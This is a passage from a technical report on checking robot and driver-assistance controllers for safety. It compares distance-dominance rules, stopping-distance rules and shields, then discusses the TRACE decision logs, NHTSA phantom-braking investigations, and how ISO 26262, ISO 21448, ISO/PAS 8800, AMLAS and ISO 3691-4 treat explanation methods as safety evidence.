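The three-step method would do better under a rule that considered only speed, and the original would do better under one that considered only clearance. Moving slowly can also lead to failure. The three-step method failed 22 tasks, all involving people or animals, after the model had commanded a fifth of normal speed or less. In 17 of them the robot ran out of time, usually because it had stalled beside the obstacle, and in the other five it touched the obstacle while moving slowly past.

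The stopping-distance rule combines speed and clearance but ignores what the obstacle might do. A robot moving at half a metre per second needs about 28 centimetres to stop, so the rule allows it to pass an obstacle at 41 centimetres. But the robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and a child walking towards it at 1 metre per second would cover 60 centimetres in that time. A rule that requires distance to dominate the decision also ignores what the obstacle might do, because distance can dominate equally whether the obstacle is a child or a bin.

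Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that checks on actions are effective at preventing collisions but can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous in context. The checks also need a definition of "unsafe" in advance and a good enough model of how the robot moves.

The benchmark also offers some evidence for explicit clearances. The systems that wrote programs avoided all contact in 95% to 99.5% of the runs in which they reached the goal, depending on the language model. For models that turned camera images directly into motor commands, the figure was 41% to 58%. The two kinds of system used different camera views and controls, so the explicit clearances may account for only part of the difference.

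### Logging what would have changed the decision

Rules on distance can also produce explanations without attributions. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes TRACE, a framework that records why a robot chose an action and what would have made it choose another. In one example, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log contains the distance, the estimated collision risk, and the lines "Would SLOW if distance ≥ 2.0m" and "Would CONTINUE if collision_risk < 0.2".

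These statements are more useful to an accident investigator than an attribution of 0.96 for distance, because they predict behaviour that anyone can test. TRACE can produce them easily because its planning layer compares possible actions against explicit constraints. If a neural network chose the action directly, the software would have to rerun the network with a distance of 2 metres to find out whether the robot would slow down.

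Temel tested TRACE on 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse, with no physical robot. TRACE traced 98.6% of the factors behind the decisions to sensor evidence. The paper reports that it also recorded the action, the alternatives and the reason for 98.1% of decisions, but counts 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4%. These results mostly reflect faults that Temel added at chosen rates, such as cutting off 2% of the reasons. The results show that the logging tolerates those faults, but not how often the faults would occur in a real warehouse.

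The paper estimates that SHAP traces only 30% to 35% of factors and LIME 25% to 30%. Temel based these figures on what each method is designed to do and didn't run either one. Such estimates can be far off. The estimated time for a SHAP explanation is 0.02 milliseconds, but Remman and Lekkas measured a time more than 3,000 times as long on their small robot controller. The comparison is therefore not evidence that TRACE explains decisions better than attributions do.

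### Braking for nothing

Any rule that makes a robot brake when an obstacle seems close will also make it brake when the sensors wrongly report one nearby. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA (2022) had received 354 complaints and estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars. According to Autoblog (2022), drivers said the cars slowed sharply without warning, often several times in one drive.

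The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026. By then it covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA (2026) lists 1,182 reports to the agency, with no crashes or injuries. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited the low demonstrated hazard and a large drop in reports, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had issued software updates aimed at the problem. The agency also found that the braking hadn't brought following vehicles close enough to cause a collision.

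Tesla's case wasn't the only one. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 69 reports in an investigation of "inadvertent automatic emergency braking" that ran from September 2023 to December 2024.

Complaint counts can't show what made the cars brake. The software may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. Braking for the shadow would satisfy a dominance rule, as in the earlier example of the cloud of steam, and a stopping-distance rule would also make the car brake needlessly. The software may instead have misread a speed limit, which would feel much the same to the driver. A dominance rule might detect that error, but only if another vehicle were close enough for the rule to apply.

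Missed hazards can be far worse. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. The two cases involve different systems and numbers of cars, so they don't give comparable rates.

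A dominance rule won't help with either kind of sensor error, and it could make the machine more vulnerable to them. A controller that satisfies the dominance rule relies heavily on distance, and so does the stopping-distance rule. If both get the distance from the same sensor, a single fault can make both fail. The stopping-distance rule should therefore have its own sensor if possible.

### What a dominance rule adds

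The table compares the two rules in the warehouse. The dominance rule has a margin of 0.05, and the stopping-distance rule can apply the brakes.

| Situation | Stopping-distance rule | Dominance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Robot relies on aisle position, box in its usual place | No intervention | Alarm |
| Same robot, box at the aisle's entrance | Brakes | No alarm |
| Robot relies on distance but brakes too weakly | Brakes | No alarm |
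| Sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there | Brakes needlessly | No alarm |
| Sensor misses an obstacle | No intervention | Doesn't apply |

The dominance rule does better only in the first row, where it gives a warning while every stop is still safe. The next two rows give practical examples of the proven result that dominance isn't sufficient for safety.

A shield can hide a bad controller, which makes the early warning more valuable. After the box moves, the shield stops the robot each time, so nobody sees a collision. The warehouse then depends on the shield alone, while its managers believe the controller is also competent. Counting how often the shield intervenes would reveal the problem, but only after the box has moved.

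Changing a reading and rerunning the controller can give the same early warning. If an engineer replaces the distance reading with the reading for an empty aisle, the robot that relies on its position still brakes at 0.7 at the usual spot, while the one that relies on distance brakes at only 0.1. The engineer doesn't have to guess which input has replaced distance.

This test misses some faults, however. Suppose a robot brakes only if its sensor detects something *and* the robot is at the usual spot. When the distance reading is replaced, the robot doesn't brake, so it seems to rely on distance as it should. Shapley values give distance and position 0.5 of the credit each, because neither has any effect without the other. Distance has no lead, so the dominance rule raises an alarm. This robot is the more dangerous one, since it won't brake for a box anywhere else. Changing its position reading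 would also expose the fault, but the engineer would first have to suspect position.

The dominance rule is therefore most useful on recorded drives, where a slow calculation does no harm and a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time instead of stopping a vehicle. While a vehicle is moving, the stopping-distance rule or a shield should control the brakes.

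## Whether safety standards can accept such a check as evidence

An engineer who has run a dominance rule on recorded drives may want to show the results to a safety assessor. Assessors usually work from a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it won't hit people or boxes in this warehouse. Narrower claims about the scanner, the brakes and the controller support that claim, and each needs its own evidence. No standard appears to mention a dominance rule, so the engineer would have to argue for including it in the safety case.

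### What the road-vehicle standards cover

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, when a "triggering condition" in the surroundings turns a weakness in the function into dangerous behaviour.

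A car that has memorised a street corner is a good example of the hazards ISO 21448 covers. Its hardware and code work as designed, but training has left it with a weakness, and a vehicle parked in a new place is the triggering condition. Under the standard, developers should look for such weaknesses and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. A dominance rule could help them find the weaknesses, but it isn't an acceptance criterion of this kind because it doesn't measure incidents.

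When Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2024, no standard explicitly covered driving AI trained on data. In December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extended the other two standards to AI. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much for detailed requirements. The document therefore concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project, and it sets no pass criterion that a dominance rule could meet.

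*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI. The paper argues that no one has done this for cars that drive themselves while the driver does something else. A dominance rule has the same problem, because nobody knows how many violations per thousand decisions correspond to a tolerable number of collisions.

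ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, so the details may change.

### The York method on a small vehicle

AMLAS, a method Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, builds a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for pedestrians and, according to the paper, the method produces 34 pieces of evidence. Developers must justify their key decisions in a log, and the people who verify the model must keep their test data from the people who train it. Hawkins and colleagues also say that experts may need to look at the explanations to judge interpretability.

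AMLAS mainly addresses models trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and tries it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle's controller received 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the obstacle and zones that could damage the cargo. After the vehicle passed the developers' tests, the plan was to verify it with 500 missions from random positions and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

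| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements near the obstacle and that its developers should return to the data stage. The evidence is weaker than these verdicts suggest. With 250 missions, the standard error of the success rate is about 3 percentage points, so the observed 57.6% is compatible with a true rate of 60%. The second requirement limits the number of steps in every mission, but the table gives only averages, so many of the random missions could have exceeded 20 steps.

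These tests found a weakness without using attributions. The vehicle might even have passed a dominance rule for the obstacle readings when it was near the obstacle, since a controller can respond strongly to an obstacle and steer into an unsafe zone to avoid it.

### Driverless trucks in warehouses

The warehouse robot falls under a different standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the brakes must be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, and must engage automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering. This is close to the stopping-distance rule.

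Intertek (2026), a testing company, says manufacturers use ISO 3691-4 with two general machinery standards, ISO 12100 for assessing risks and ISO 13849-1 for the reliability of safety controls. ISO 13849-1 grades reliability from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Systems that detect people in the truck's path must meet at least level d, according to Texas Instruments (2025), which sells sensors for this purpose. Level d means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

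The hypothetical rule in the earlier example of rare hazards missed one unsafe approach in 10,000. At 20 approaches an hour, that is one miss every 500 hours. This rate can be compared only loosely with a performance level, which describes failures of the safety equipment and not mistakes by a rule that is running correctly. Still, where a certified scanner can protect people, it is a better choice than such a rule.

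Robots that work outside factories and warehouses may fall under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. ISO is replacing the 2014 edition, and *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is the final draft of the replacement.

### Which explanations suit which purpose

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of attributions against these standards. It derives 19 criteria for evidence from AMLAS and the three road-vehicle standards, covering seven stages of a vehicle's development and use. It then assesses whether each kind of explanation could in principle meet each criterion, regardless of how well it is implemented.

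ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition activates a weakness in an AI system, causing an error that spreads through the vehicle. Priyadershi and colleagues turned this description into a requirement for a directed path from the triggering condition to the hazardous behaviour. A causal diagram meets the requirement because its arrows have directions, while SHAP does not because it produces only a ranked list of inputs.

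| Kind of explanation | What it produces | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Causes traced from an outcome | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning | The model's stated reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
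| GradCAM | Heat map over an image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at each stage, they gave two points for a criterion met and one for a criterion partly met. They called causal methods necessary at a stage if

$$\frac{\text{best causal score}-\text{best other score}}{\text{highest possible score}}\ge 30\%$$

The best causal method scored 8 out of 8 for identifying hazards, and the best other method scored 3, a gap of 62.5 percentage points. The gap was 50 points for investigating incidents and for managing data. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages. SHAP was admissible for defining safety requirements and for verifying a model, while GradCAM was admissible only for verification. At runtime, causal models and written reasoning tied at 4 out of 6.

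Under this scheme, a dominance rule based on SHAP could be evidence in verification but not the main evidence about what caused a crash. The runtime result for SHAP may not apply to the rule, because a running count of violations might meet two of the runtime criteria, detecting anomalies and providing a continuously updated indicator, better than a ranking alone.

The scores also depend on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues assume that "causal" evidence must show what happens when someone changes a cause, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They classify SHAP as a measure of association, which is debatable for a controller because SHAP intervenes on the controller by replacing its inputs and rerunning it. But SHAP doesn't intervene on the warehouse, so it wouldn't show what happens when somebody moves the box.

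They then tested three of the six methods on 1,996 real driving clips with an Nvidia driving model. They altered the camera images in seven ways, such as changing the brightness or adding fog or rain, and recorded how far the planned path shifted. The methods produced the expected types of output, but their definitions made that almost certain, so how often the output was right is more informative.

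- In cases where the path's endpoint moved by more than a metre but the model's written reason stayed the same, SHAP put the actual alteration among its top five features 52.9% of the time. In one case, a change in brightness moved the path by 32 metres, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth.
- At the strictest of three settings, the causal model linked only three of the seven alterations to the path, and at the usual setting it linked four. Finding the root cause from later signals worked no better than always guessing the most common one, at 30.4% against 30.8%.
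- The written reasoning changed in 48.4% of the cases with the largest shifts in the path.
- Simply comparing the path with and without each alteration revealed an effect for all seven.

The SHAP figures are weak evidence about attributions on a controller, because Priyadershi and colleagues applied SHAP to a second model that predicted the size of the shift and explained only about 12% of the variation. The last result also supports changing an input and rerunning the system.

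All four researchers work for Nvidia and did the scoring themselves, but they plan to have outsiders repeat it. They also accept that a method can fail a criterion and still be useful for finding suspicious cases, as long as nobody presents it as the causal evidence.

### What certification experts expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI and certification. The experts thought explanations could expose errors such as bias in a model but couldn't show whether the model was safe to use. They had found explanations helpful for discussing a model with other experts, but less helpful when the relationships in the data were unknown or very complex. They lacked guidance on when to use which method and saw no objective way to judge an explanation's quality. They were more hopeful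 about formal verification and systems with a transparent design.

These are the opinions of a small group in a fast-moving field, but later work mostly agrees. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, in *AI Certification*, combined the interviews with a study of how companies document AI, and concluded that certification will rest mainly on the process used to build a system, with explanations in a supporting role. All three also worked on the interviews, so their conclusion is not independent confirmation. Priyadershi and colleagues, who are more independent, agree that popular attribution methods leave gaps, but they see a larger role for causal explanations, at least in principle.

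### Test, supporting evidence or safety function

A dominance rule could have three roles in a safety case, and the paperwork grows with the rule's responsibility.

| Role | What depends on the result | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Development test | Whether a trained network goes on to further tests | Reason for the chosen input, settings fixed in advance, results on planted faults, record of exceptions |
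| Supporting evidence | How much confidence to place in a claim that other tests support | The same, plus the rule's known blind spots and any conflicting results |
| Safety function | Whether a moving machine stops | All of the above, plus the required reliability level, failure analysis, response time, proof of independence and validation on the machine |

The hazard analysis should provide the reason for choosing an input. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the starting points that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for AI safety requirements, including the safety analysis, the definition of the possible inputs and weaknesses found in operation. For the warehouse robot, the document could state that a collision with a misplaced box is a hazard and that only the range reading shows where the box is. It should also explain why distance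 must outweigh speed, since the textbook braking law does not satisfy such a rule.

The record of exceptions covers every violation that the developer accepts, such as the delivery vehicle's sensible stop at a red light. Each entry should contain the readings, the command, the attributions, the version of the network, and who accepted the violation and why. A developer could make any controller pass by adding enough exemptions, so if the developer then exempts all red lights, the record should also state how many decisions this removes from the check and which other test covers them.

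The attribution software needs its own evidence that it works correctly, because a bug in it could let a faulty controller pass the check. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on confidence in software tools. The planted-fault test described earlier could supply some of the evidence needed.

The rule could be used as supporting evidence for a claim such as "the robot responds to boxes wherever they stand". The main evidence would be drives with moved boxes. A pass would add a little confidence about situations that the drives didn't include, but the safety case should still be sufficient if an assessor ignored it.

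The third role is the hardest to justify. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a runtime monitor called FAME can serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, which requires such mechanisms to be independent and to detect a sufficient share of faults. A dominance rule is not very independent, because it reruns the controller's own network on the same distance reading. For a warehouse truck, the developer would also have to follow the steps that DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, sets out for ISO 13849-1: specify the safety function's performance level, build the function to that level, validate it and document the result.

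A monitor that only records violations avoids most of these problems, provided it can't slow down the controller or interfere with the brakes. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers are expected to collect data from vehicles in use and re-examine the safety argument periodically. A rise in violations after a warehouse rearranges its shelves would be a good reason to re-examine it.

### Duties to keep records

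The law requires some records but doesn't appear to require attributions. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and explain the system's output to users. An AI safety component in a warehouse truck can count as high-risk if the truck needs an outside assessment. Road vehicles mostly follow separate approval rules. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, so manufacturers need to check which dates apply. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber note that the Act leaves technical details to future standards.

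UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a recorder that stores events such as switching the system on, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres. *2.8 Explainability*, by Omeiza and Kunze, reports that Britain's National Physical Laboratory recommended storing key data from before, during and after an accident and making automated decisions explainable. This was advice to a law reform consultation, not a legal duty.

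An investigator could apply a dominance rule after a crash only if the manufacturer had kept the controller's inputs at each step, its commands, the exact network and the baseline, as well as a list of events. The investigator could then recompute the attributions and, as with the TRACE logs, work out what would have made the machine act differently.
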